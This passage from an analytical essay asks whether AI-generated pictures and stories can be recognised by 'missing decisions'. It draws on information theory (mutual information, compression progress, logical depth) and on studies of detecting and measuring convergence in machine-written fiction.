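The problem with this reply is that people are good at making up reasons afterwards. If any reason the novelist can think of counts, every detail becomes a decision. A firmer check is to change the detail and see whether anything else in the book gets worse. If the letter could just as well arrive on Wednesday, then Tuesday is poor evidence of a decision, whatever the novelist says about it. Chiang's example of a thriller with every sentence replaced applies a version of this check to a whole book.

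### Prompting, selecting and editing

Some people who work with generators say they make choices constantly. Tim Boucher replied to Stephenson that using AI is entirely a matter of editorial choices. The artist asks for something, judges the result, modifies it and tries again, then selects and arranges a final set. These choices all fit the definition, and Chiang accepts part of Boucher's argument. He says that someone who used tens of thousands of words to control an image in fine detail would deserve to be called an artist. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E 2 to arrive at the twenty he exhibited.

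But choosing between finished pictures doesn't settle every detail in them. Miller made about 5,000 images for each one he showed. Suppose a picture has twelve independent features, and each comes out the way he wants half the time. He would need 4,096 attempts on average to get all twelve right at once, and a detailed picture has far more than twelve features. Revision takes far fewer attempts because the artist can keep what works and change the rest. Miller also revised, repeatedly telling the program to alter its images.

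A work made this way might show very few missing decisions even though a generator produced every pixel. A viewer looking for them would probably take it for human work. That is a mistake if the aim is to detect machine-made pictures, but not if the aim is to find out whether somebody thought about the picture.

### Whether a generator can choose

The definition doesn't require the maker to be human. A generator has alternatives, but it may lack a reason for choosing one of them. Chiang says a language model has no such reason, because it feels nothing, desires nothing and doesn't intend to communicate. His argument may settle whether the output is art or even language, but someone looking at a poster can see only whether its details fit together, not what its maker felt.

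Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the basket contains margarine, he should correct his list. But if butter is on the shopper's own list, the shopper has put the wrong thing in the basket. A generator's learned probabilities resemble the detective's list, because training corrects them to match what people have already made. A plan that a generator writes before drawing a picture is more like the shopper's list. If the plan has a man leaving the ships and the picture shows him approaching them, the picture is wrong. A generator that detected this error and redrew the man would have something very close to a reason for the direction he walks in.

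Varying the request is a better test than asking a generator to explain a detail afterwards, because it can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. Someone could ask for a hundred posters about burning the ships and a hundred about going back to them. If the man walks towards the ships equally often in both sets, the theme had no influence on his direction. If his direction usually changes with the theme, the generator is connecting the two, whatever one calls the process. Pueyo expects future models to reason about details in this way.

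### Borrowed choices

Somebody made every picture and text in the training data, so a generated work is full of details that somebody once chose. Chiang says that most of the choices in a generated image come from similar paintings online. The original reason for a detail can be missing in the generated work. For example, an illustrator presumably drew an English coat because the subject was a nineteenth-century Englishman, but the coat no longer makes sense when the model draws it on a conquistador.

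Human artists borrow too. Piero took the angels in his *Baptism* from earlier pictures, but he adapted them, keeping their role of holding the robe and rearranging them to suit a tall panel. When a generator copies a whole convention, such as a saint with the right halo and attribute, the reasons for the details still apply, and a viewer will find nothing wrong. Missing decisions should therefore be easier to spot when a prompt combines things that rarely appear together in the training data, because then somebody has to work out how the borrowed parts fit.

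### Photographs

Photographs look like a counterexample to this approach because a photographer chooses so few of the details. In *Photography and Representation* (1981), the philosopher Roger Scruton argued that an ideal photograph has a causal relation to its subject, whereas the painter's intention connects a painting to its subject. It makes sense to ask why a painter included a particular crease in a sleeve, but in a photograph the crease is usually there because the sleeve had one. Scruton knew that real photographers stage, crop and retouch, but he thought they were then borrowing the methods of painting. Chiang disagrees and thinks the art of photography lies in the many choices that photographers make.

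Details in a photograph that nobody chose still fit together because one scene caused them all, and this is what matters for detection. In a snapshot of a street after a storm, the pavement shines, people carry folded umbrellas and a man steps round a puddle. The photographer chose none of these details, which are all there because it rained. Boucher compares a one-line prompt for "dog on a bike" to a snapshot of an actual dog on a bike, since both take almost no work. The comparison is fair as far as effort goes, but the photographer had a real dog in front of the camera, and its shadow, its collar and the bike's worn tyres all come from the same moment.

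A viewer who suspects that a generator made a photograph should look for details that have no reason to be there and share no cause with the rest of the scene. Common connections between details won't help much, because a generator trained on millions of photographs will have learned that umbrellas go with wet streets. Rarer connections may be more useful, such as whether the coats people are wearing fit the date on a concert poster.

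### Chance and rules

In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara published instructions for making a poem by cutting the words out of a newspaper article, shaking them in a bag, and copying them down in the order they come out. Tzara had a reason for using this method, but nobody chooses the order of the words in such a poem. A reader looking for missing decisions would find them in every line and might wrongly conclude that a machine wrote it. The reader can avoid this mistake only by knowing, or guessing, how the poet worked.

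Rules are easier to recognise than chance. One poster in Pueyo's competition, by Amaury, was a chessboard on which every square was a real place. He wrote code that drew the dark squares from real elevation and seabed data, and he put rooks on five strategic passages, including Suez and Gibraltar. He didn't choose each contour line, but he chose the rule that produced them, and his reason fits the poster's theme of geography as the board on which history plays out. A viewer who works out the rule can explain thousands of lines.

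### Boilerplate

A lawyer who pastes a standard clause into a contract decides to include it, but somebody else chose its words, perhaps a century ago. Similarly, the sender of a greeting card picks the card, but a stranger wrote the verse. Chiang notes that some writing "simply needs to exist", for instance to satisfy a bureaucratic requirement, and he doesn't expect it to involve thousands of choices.

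Looking for missing decisions is nearly useless on texts that would show few visible choices whether a person or a generator wrote them, so a reader should decline to give a verdict. These texts overlap with the formulaic writing that causes trouble for perplexity detectors, and examining meaning instead of word probabilities doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

### Deliberate vagueness

Leaving something out can also be a decision. Artists blur details they haven't worked out, as Ilzo noted, but they also blur things they understand well. Penny mentions the spinning wheels in Velázquez's *Las Hilanderas*, whose spokes blur because that is how a turning wheel looks. The missing spokes are therefore evidence of a decision, and it would be a mistake to count them as missing decisions.

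Plain surfaces raise the same difficulty. A commenter on Stephenson's post discusses a picture of a bare concrete wall with chain-link fencing, probably in a basement or a parking structure, where nobody was making artistic choices. The commenter then describes a cathedral in Girardot, Colombia, whose architect persuaded very conservative clients that poured concrete could express something spiritual. Close-ups of the two walls might look much the same, and a viewer would have to see the rest of the building to know which one somebody had chosen for its looks.

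## What does low information per detail mean?

A detail that nobody chose for a reason usually tells an observer very little, and information theory can make this more precise. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the writer Gwern counts the bits a person contributes when using an image generator. A typical blog illustration is the first picture from a prompt of one to three words. Gwern puts the blogger's contribution at under 10 bits, because the blogger was likely to type one of only a few short phrases. Ten bits are enough to pick one picture out of 1,024 equally likely ones.

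He compares this with an illustration he made for his website's error page. It shows an eye in a jar inside a damaged alchemist's circle and alludes to an artificial being in *Fullmetal Alchemist* that escapes from its jar. His total for this picture is under 65 bits.

| What Gwern contributed | How he counts it | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | more than 9,000 earlier ratings of pictures, counted as log₂ 9,000 | 13 |
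| Style reference | one ready-made style out of perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| Prompt | about 40 characters at under 0.5 bits each | 20 |
| Selection | 5 to 10 rounds of picking the best of four, at up to 2 bits each | 20 |
| Inpainting | erasing about a ninth of the picture and having it redrawn | 2.1 |
| Upscaling | one of two settings | 1 |

Gwern calls these upper bounds because his choices were probably quite predictable. Picking one of four pictures gives 2 bits only if all four were equally likely to be chosen. If someone who knew the project would have given one picture a 70% chance and the others 10% each, the choice gives 1.36 bits on average. If three of the four had mangled hands, the choice gives almost no information. A popular style takes fewer than 9 bits to specify, and the prompt was mostly a catchphrase that he was already illustrating.

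The bounds are also rough. Choosing among 1,000 styles takes about 10 bits, and choosing one ninth of a picture takes 3.2, so the total should be about 67. The personalisation figure is the hardest to defend. Picking one item out of 9,000 takes 13 bits, but 9,000 separate ratings could hold thousands of bits about Gwern's taste, and nobody knows how many of those affected this picture. The same ratings also influence everything else he generates, so they are better evidence of who made the picture than of what it means.

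Even so, the gap between the two illustrations is probably real. Gwern estimates that his picture has about six times the information of the blogger's and took perhaps a hundred times the work. Much of that work went into rejecting malformed samples, which improved the picture without adding anything about alchemy. He thinks a perfect model offering four pictures at a time could have reached his image in under 30 rounds.

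### Why meaningless ornament seems informative

The file for a detailed picture is far larger than 65 bits, and most of the additional bits come from the generator. Shannon's measure of information, surprisal, underlies both perplexity and the number of bits needed to encode pixels. It counts every unpredictable bit equally. A meaningless squiggle on a column scores highly because nobody could have guessed its exact shape. By this measure, a picture covered in pointless ornament contains more information than a careful drawing with clean lines.

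The paradox goes away once "hard to predict" is separated from "informative about something else". Mutual information measures how much one thing tells an observer about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $X$, and $H(X,Y)$ is the average number needed to specify both $X$ and $Y$. If a hat helps to predict a coat, describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The difference is their mutual information, which is zero for two unrelated squiggles. According to Gwern, looking closely at one part of a good picture helps a viewer predict the rest, but a viewer learns nothing about other nonsense details by looking at one of them.

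In an invented example, a picture of a street has twelve details: a car, a shop sign, a building, and nine smaller things such as a coat, a street lamp and a newspaper. Each detail has eight equally likely options, so it takes 3 bits to specify.

If the maker picks every detail independently, the picture takes 12 × 3 = 36 bits to specify, and knowing the coat doesn't help predict the lamp or any other detail.

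Now suppose the details fit together. The car shows which of eight decades it is, the language on the sign shows which of eight countries, and the building shows which of eight kinds of neighbourhood. Given that period and place, only two of the eight coats would make sense, and each of the other small details is also narrowed to two options. The three large details take 9 bits and the nine small ones take 1 bit each, for a total of 18. The other 18 bits are shared structure, meaning information the details have in common.

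In this second picture, the coat is informative because it alone narrows the possible settings from 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 128. If someone drew the nine small details at random, each would have a one in four chance of suiting the setting, so all nine would suit it about once in $2^{18}$ = 262,144 pictures. That rules out random drawing, but a generator that has learned which coats go with which cars could still make all nine fit.

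The coherent picture needs half as many bits as the incoherent one, so a test that treats predictability as a sign of AI would flag the wrong picture. Real pictures don't come divided into twelve details with eight options each, so nobody can measure these numbers directly from a picture, and a different division would give different totals.

### Default and arbitrary details

A detail can carry little information in two ways. A default detail is what nearly anyone would expect, such as a purple gradient on a new company's website. An arbitrary detail is surprising, but nothing else depends on it, like the ornaments on Ilzo's ruined gateway.

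Defaults carry little information because an observer can't learn more from a detail, on average, than it takes to specify that detail. Suppose websites use one of eight typefaces 95% of the time and the other seven split the remaining 5% equally. Specifying a site's typeface takes only 0.43 bits on average, so it can reveal at most 0.43 bits about the site's purpose. An arbitrary typeface, drawn evenly from all eight, takes 3 bits to specify but still reveals nothing about the purpose.

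A default can be a good, deliberate authorial decision. A designer may choose a common typeface because people find it easy to read. But an observer would expect the same typeface if nobody had thought about it, so it is poor evidence of whether anyone made a decision.

Telling a generator to be less ordinary may only replace defaults with arbitrary details. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a Claude add-on with more than a million installs, steers the model away from standard system fonts, purple gradients and stock page components. Its prompt tells the model never to "converge on common choices". The blog post *What makes slop, slop?* argues that this instruction turns a lack of information into a lack of intent and confuses the user with irrelevant details.

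In the typeface example, if the generator drops the most common typeface and picks evenly among the other seven, specifying its choice takes 2.81 bits. But if it picks the same way for a funeral director and a skate shop, a reader still learns nothing about either business from the typeface. Alternatively, every copy of the model might switch to the same second choice, which would then become the new default.

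The post gives no measurements, and its criticism leaves out part of what the add-on does. According to Anthropic's description, the add-on also tells the model to identify the site's purpose, its audience and a specific visual style before writing any code. If that works, the funeral director and the skate shop will get different typefaces because their purposes and audiences differ. The instruction to avoid common choices can't match a typeface to a site by itself.

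There is some evidence that unusual wording in generated fiction does not reliably fit its context. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers closely read short passages of fiction and judge whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, fitted their context and seemed original. In the main study, half of the passages came from the New Yorker, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, generated the other half from summaries of the human passages. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria, and they also measured how rare its word sequences were in the models' training text.

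Rarer expressions fitted their context less often in the generated passages, while rarity had no detectable effect in the human ones. For each standard deviation of added rarity, the odds of fitting fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. One would expect this if the models' unusual phrases were more often arbitrary. However, both models are small by current standards, and the study tested only five passages each from two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that one of their expressions counted as creative were about half those for human writing. In one very rare phrase that didn't fit its context, GPT-5 had somebody whisper a blessing in a way "that embarrassed the chairs".

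The study also found that 91% of judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions, across human and generated text, were not "creative". The writers marked only about 8% of all expressions as unsuited to their context, so most of the rare ones were probably unremarkable. A more telling example is a human writer's line about "the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses common word sequences but which one judge rated creative, partly because it foreshadows what is coming. The line is informative about the rest of the story without being hard to predict word by word.

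### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a theory of why predictable and random detail are both boring. He treats an observer as a program that keeps finding shorter ways to describe what it has seen. Something is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is called compression progress. Someone sitting in a dark room gets bored because there is soon nothing left to learn. Static on a screen is also boring, because it keeps surprising viewers but they can't learn to predict it.

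The street pictures fit this theory well. In the table, the viewer starts out knowing how common each option is but not which details go together. Every detail in the all-default street has one option at 95%.

| Street picture | Bits before the viewer looks for a pattern | Bits afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Independent details | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Details that fit a period and place | 36 | 18 | 18 |

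Gwern applies the same idea to generated pictures. Once viewers have guessed that the prompt was something like "a confused economist", they can learn nothing more from the picture, however much pseudo-detail it contains.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever still looks random to that observer. The researchers trained language models to predict how rows of black and white cells would look after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. Under one rule, the models quickly learned everything they could. Under another, equally short rule, they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving throughout training, and only this rule gave high epiplexity. These results correspond closely to the dark room,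 the static and a picture worth studying, in that order.

Both measures depend on what the observer knows. Someone who knows nothing about cars or coats can't get from 36 bits to 18 and will see the coherent street as unrelated objects, while a historian of the period may see the whole pattern at once. Compression progress also doesn't require a maker. Schmidhuber's examples include the law of gravity, which compresses many observations of falling apples. An observer who makes compression progress on a picture has found structure in it, but still has to work out whether that structure came from somebody's decisions.

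### Logical depth

Shared structure can also take little effort to produce. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett rejects mutual information between distant parts of an object as a measure of its organisation, using the example of a piece of glass smashed with a hammer. The fragments have matching surfaces, so you can infer a lot about each one from its neighbours, but it took only a moment to make them. Similarly, a picture could repeat a random tile pattern on two opposite walls, and you could predict one wall perfectly from the other even though the pattern was meaningless.

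Bennett prefers a measure he calls logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer would take to produce an object from something close to its shortest description. A million zeros are shallow because a one-line program prints them immediately. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the list itself and copying a list is quick. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have produced it.

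For the exact definition, imagine feeding a computer random programs. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it ever outputs $x$ and then stops, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The object $x$ is $t$ steps deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

With $b = 10$, quick routes account for less than 1/1,024 of the total probability of arriving at $x$, so an observer can be fairly sure that $x$ has a long history.

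*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes an earlier passage in which Bennett applies this to messages. He says their value lies in the "parts predictable only with difficulty", rather than in the unpredictable parts or the obvious repetitions. The sender has done work that the receiver doesn't have to repeat. The widower's second cup is an example, because a reader who has finished the novel can see why it had to be there but would have struggled to predict it.

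Depth doesn't identify authorial decisions either. It counts any kind of computation, including evolution and whatever goes on inside a neural network, so a generated picture could be deep even if nobody decided anything about it. Depth is also impossible to compute in general. Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that one can prove, with enormous effort, that a deep object is deep, but not that a shallow object is shallow. Showing that nothing lies behind a picture's details would require proving that the picture is shallow.

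### How much of an intention can reach the work

Under the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. This limits how much a generated work can reveal about what a person meant by it.

Let $M$ be what the person means the picture to express, $P$ the prompt, and $W$ the finished work. There are two ways to split up what the prompt and the work together reveal about $M$:

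$$I(M;P,W) = I(M;P) + I(M;W \mid P) = I(M;W) + I(M;P \mid W)$$

The term $I(M;W \mid P)$ is what the work reveals about the intention to someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero, because the generator had only the prompt to go on. The term $I(M;P \mid W)$ can't be negative, so removing it leaves

$$I(M;W) \le I(M;P) \le H(P)$$

Suppose a woman wants a portrait of her father to express one of eight equally likely feelings about him, which takes 3 bits to specify. Her prompt is compatible with four of them, so it conveys 1 bit. An excellent generator will give the portrait one definite feeling, say resentment, which a viewer may read easily. But even if the generator follows the prompt, there is only a one in four chance that this is the feeling she had in mind. The portrait looks as though she had specified all 3 bits, whereas a worse generator might have made a vaguer one.

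Selections need a little more care. Suppose a program shows a red picture and a blue one in random order, and a man who wants blue picks the one on the left. "Left" reveals nothing about what he wanted to someone who can't see the two pictures, yet the blue picture he ends up with reveals it completely. The inequality still works if the choices are counted together with the options on offer. Let $A$ stand for everything the person does, including prompts, selections and edits, and $R$ for the generator's random numbers. The work depends only on $A$ and $R$, and $R$ alone says nothing about $M$, so

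$$I(M;W) \le I(M;A \mid R) \le H(A)$$

If Gwern's counts are right, the blogger's illustration carries at most 10 bits about what the blogger meant, and the eye in the jar carries at most about 65 bits about what Gwern meant. A better generator wouldn't change either limit.

The result assumes that the person's actions are the only route from the intention to the work. A generator with access to earlier conversations or the person's essays has another source of information, which the calculation would have to include. Gwern suggests that a model with access to his whole website might work out what he was thinking. The quantities are averages over many possible intentions, so a single picture can still match its maker's idea by luck.

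The intention also has to exist independently of the generator's random draws. People often find out what they want by looking at what they get, as the illustrator Niemann does. If the woman sees the resentful portrait and realises that she feels resentful, the picture has helped to form her intention. The picture can then express that intention fully, even though her prompt conveyed 1 bit.

Finally, the inequality limits only what a work can tell us about the person's intention, and the work can be informative about other things. Finzi and colleagues point out that such results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. By Shannon's measure, the rules already contained everything it learned, but no human player could have worked it out from them. In the same way, a short prompt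 asking for a street in Vienna in 1890 can produce details that are new and useful to the person who typed it. Gwern says that a work is uninformative if its prompt could replace it with no loss. A generated proof of a theorem doesn't meet that condition, even if the prompt was one line long, because the request can't substitute for the proof.

### Working back from the finished work

The inequality can't be used to test whether a work was generated, because a detector has access only to $W$. A painter who decided every detail and someone who typed three words could produce identical pictures. How much information a work carries about its maker's intention depends on how the work would have differed if the maker had meant something else, and that can't be determined from one picture.

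Someone who has the prompt can do better. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate the share of a text's surprisal that the person's input explains:

$$\text{human contribution} = \frac{\text{cost without the input} - \text{cost given the input}}{\text{cost without the input}}$$

If a language model needs 1,000 bits to encode a story without seeing the prompt and 840 with it, the person who wrote the prompt contributed 16% of the information. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, this measure gave 92.86% for a request to edit a text and 16.14% for a request to write one. People also judged which case in each of 1,500 pairs involved more human contribution. They agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time, although the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

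The team also estimates a person's minimum contribution from the text alone. The method sets a ceiling on how surprising the text could be to a model that had a suitable prompt, and attributes any surprisal above that to a person. The estimates agreed with people's judgments on 92.87% of the same pairs. But the method can't distinguish a decision from an arbitrary detail. If the ceiling is 800 bits, a text with 1,000 bits of surprisal gets a minimum of 20%. Adding random oddities that raise the surprisal to 1,200 bits would raise the minimum to 33%, even if a generator had supplied them. A very predictable text with 700 bits would get −14%, which the researchers interpret as little or no necessary human contribution. They warn that informational contribution isn't the same as creativity or originality.

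People can also miss the real reasons for a detail. Gwern admits that few readers will immediately connect all the ideas behind his eye in a jar, and someone who has never heard of *Fullmetal Alchemist* might take the damaged circle for random decoration.

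## Can missing decisions be measured in text?

Details that nobody chose are hard to count, because a reader may have overlooked the reason for one. Researchers have mostly measured how far generated texts repeat one another's choices and differ from what people write, which is easier. The largest study of this kind, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a program could recognise generated short stories from their plot, characters and handling of time, leaving out questions about wording.

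### Turning stories into multiple-choice answers

The researchers took 10,272 human stories from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of published books. A language model read each story and inferred a writing prompt of at most 120 words. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. Including the originals, the dataset contains 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

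To decide what to measure, the researchers set aside 600 stories, six versions for each of 100 prompts. GPT-5.1 summarised each story under headings such as plot, setting and perspective, so that later steps would work from the content and not the prose. It then compared the versions and turned their differences into closed questions, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the story, and how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they call features. Gemini 3 Flash read every story and answered all the questions.

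The researchers used these answers to train a standard classifier, built from decision trees, to separate human stories from generated ones. They tested it on 8,262 stories from 1,377 prompts that weren't in its training data. Their main version uses 257 features and leaves out 47 that depend on style.

### How well the answers identify generated stories

Five of every six test stories were generated, so a program that called everything AI would be 83% accurate. The researchers therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and generated stories. That program would get an F1 of 91% on generated stories and 0% on human ones, so its macro-F1 would be only 45%.

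| What the classifier used | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2 |
| 30 core narrative features | 84.8 |
| 39 style features | 85.8 |
| All 304 features | 96.0 |
| The text itself (a trained classifier, ModernBERT) | 99.9 |
| The text itself (Binoculars, without training on these stories) | 55.9 |

The core features are the 30 answers that consistently separated human from generated stories across all five models. They alone do nearly as well as the style features, so the stories clearly differ in more than their prose.

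But detecting these particular stories doesn't require plot features. ModernBERT made almost no mistakes while reading at most 512 tokens of each one, which is a page or two. The narrative classifier makes too many mistakes to justify accusing a writer. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 11% of the human stories as AI and about 2% of the generated ones as human. At those rates, if a magazine received 900 human stories and 100 generated ones, about half the stories the classifier flagged as AI would be human.

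The researchers checked several simpler explanations for the result. The human stories were longer, but the classifier scored the same 93.2% on a subset with matching lengths. Some models had reproduced passages from famous stories such as *The Yellow Wallpaper*, but removing the affected prompts made no real difference. Scores varied a little by genre, from 90.0% for mysteries to 96.2% for historical fiction.

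They also tested whether editing the style would hide the signal. Gemini rewrote clichés, purple prose and five other kinds of fault in 278 of its own stories, guided by examples from professional writers. Macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. These edits leave the plot unchanged, so a large drop would have suggested that the features were measuring wording. The test covers only one model, and its edits are much milder than the fine-tuning that cut detection of creative writing from 97% to 3%. It also doesn't cover users who ask for a different plot.

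### The choices that differ

The table gives some of the largest differences, with the generated figures averaged over the five models.

| Choice | Human stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue includes philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the story | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
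| Smell is a prominent sense | 57% | 82% |
| Story refers to a named text or author | 47% | 24% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Generated stories tend to show fear through physical signs such as a tight chest or a cold sweat, while human authors more often just write that the character was afraid. Human authors also more often leave the moral unstated and include subplots.

On a five-point scale for jumps in time, human stories average 2.40 and generated ones 2.12. That difference is smaller than Russell and colleagues suggest when they write that a human mystery might open at the funeral and spiral back through decades, while a generated one runs from the first clue to the reveal. A classifier that used only the features about time had a macro-F1 of 62.0%, the lowest of the nine groups of narrative features. Features about characters did best, at 80.2%.

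No single choice is strong evidence. If a story is equally likely to be human or generated, a narrator who comments on the theme raises the chance that it was generated to about 60%, and characters who feel every emotion in their bodies raise it to 68%. The classifier does better by combining many such clues, although they overlap a good deal. Removing any one group of features lowered its score by at most 1.2 points.

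The models also differ from one another. Gossip drives the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories and in 44% to 55% of those from the other sources, and 88% of Gemini's settings are bleak and oppressive. The classifier scored 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. When it was wrong, it usually confused one model with another.

To measure how unusual a story's whole set of answers is, the researchers calculated its average distance from the 25 most similar stories and converted this to a rarity rank from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (rare). The mean rank was 0.71 for human stories and 0.49 for generated ones. The human version was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of prompts. Some of this gap may arise because the collection has five generated stories for every human one, which gives a generated story more chances to have close matches. But human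 stories were also about a fifth more spread out around their own average, a measure that the imbalance affects much less.

Rarity would still make a poor detector. A random human story is rarer than a random generated one only 73% of the time, and the rarest 1% of the test stories consisted of 42 human and 41 generated ones.

### Typical choices and missing ones

The classifier mostly detects a preference for default choices, which are still choices. Its results have much less to do with arbitrary details, like the ornaments on the ruined gateway.

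Some of the results count against the idea that generated stories are full of unconnected details. Gemini rated how far each story's subplots and flourishes serve a central theme, and generated stories scored higher (4.74 out of 5, against 4.41). They also had more continuous chains of cause and effect, and their settings mirrored the characters' moods more closely. Rain that falls because the hero is sad fits the rest of a generated story, but it falls for the same reason in a great many other stories.

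These ratings may be too coarse to settle the matter. A story can deserve a 5 for unity and still contain a dozen objects that serve no purpose. A model may also give a high unity rating to any story that repeatedly states its theme.

The feature closest to a missing decision is how far a revelation makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes. The widower's second cup would count, because its meaning becomes clear only in the last chapter. On a five-point scale, human stories averaged 3.28 on this feature and generated ones 2.95, a modest difference in the expected direction.

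### What else could explain the gap

Professional editors had accepted the human stories for publication, and some are by authors such as Poe and Wilde. The study has no amateur stories for comparison. Beginners may well explain the theme and avoid subplots too. If so, some of the gap between the human and AI stories reflects the human writers' experience. Some of it may also reflect differences between older and newer fiction.

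The prompts probably also contributed. The model that wrote them was instructed to convey each story's essence, theme or style and give a clear sense of direction. One prompt describes a bone specialist who joins a police investigation, work that ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A generator given the lesson in its prompt is probably more likely to state it in the story. The original authors had no such instructions. A user who asked for an unstated theme, or supplied a detailed outline, might get something much less typical.

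Gemini, which did the scoring, gave consistent answers over five repeated runs. Two people also answered 240 of the questions for 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was lower, at 0.74.

A later audit, in Payam's *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), was less reassuring. Payam rescored 14 of the features in 200 of the generated stories, starting from labels suggested by an AI. The new answers matched Gemini's original answers 85.5% of the time on whether the narration is in the first, second or third person, but only 34.5% of the time on how fully the ending closes the story and 29.0% on how explicit the causal links are. An exact match is a strict test, and one person's labels aren't necessarily better than Gemini's. In a sample of 40 prompts, the distance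 between stories by different models was 38% lower when they shared a prompt than when their prompts were merely similar, based on the original answers, but only 19% lower based on the new ones. The audit left out the human stories, so it doesn't show whether the gap between human and generated fiction would also shrink.

### Asking for the same story many times

A more direct way to find a generator's defaults is to give it the same opening repeatedly. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, did this with a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations, and no policeman in them did anything similar. Fifty policemen told the man to take the second left, 18 told him to take the second right, and 16 of the continuations mentioned a bakery.

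To someone who has read ten of these continuations, the bakery looks like what the model puts on a street when the story doesn't call for anything else. Someone who read only one might take it for a nice concrete detail.

The researchers turned this into a score for each passage of a story. They cut the story off at every earlier point, had a model write 20 continuations from each cut, and had GPT-4 judge whether something similar to the passage happened in them. If $p_j$ is the share of continuations from cut $j$ that echo the passage, then passage $i$ scores

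$$\text{uniqueness}_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 0.9^{\,j}\,\ln p_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 0.9^{\,j}}$$

Early cuts count for more because it is more telling when the model reaches the same event from the opening alone. If half of the continuations echo a passage, it scores 0.7, and if a twentieth do, it scores 3.0. Passages with no echoes seem to score about 13.8, so a story's average depends heavily on how many of them it has.

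The test used 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. Human stories scored much higher than generated ones, and more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's. LLaMA-3's stories scored only 0.6 points higher on the television plots and 1.6 higher on the forum stories when they were compared with GPT-4's continuations instead of LLaMA-3's own, so the two companies' models shared many ideas. When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories, their uniqueness scores fell by only 4% on average, while their perplexity fell by 15%.

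Both models are old now, and the comparison favours people because it measures only how often a model would repeat a human plot. Twenty people continuing the same opening might also repeat one another, but the researchers didn't test that. Any unexpected event also raises the score, whether or not it suits the story. A policeman who burst into song would probably score as highly as Kafka's policeman, whose answer suits a story about a man who has lost his way.

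Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition on a larger scale. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what real users had typed. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the similarity of each pair, where 1 means essentially the same. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

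The answers do converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and a format. It found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests.

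Counting the ideas makes the repetition easier to see. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Averaged over all the topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of classifiable responses. The most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, lowered that share to about 35%.

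Neither study has a human comparison, and people have also called time a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. Payam reports that Wenger and Kenett found in 2026 that models' answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another more than people's answers did. The same is probably true of metaphors, though nobody knows how large the difference is.

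### What expert readers notice

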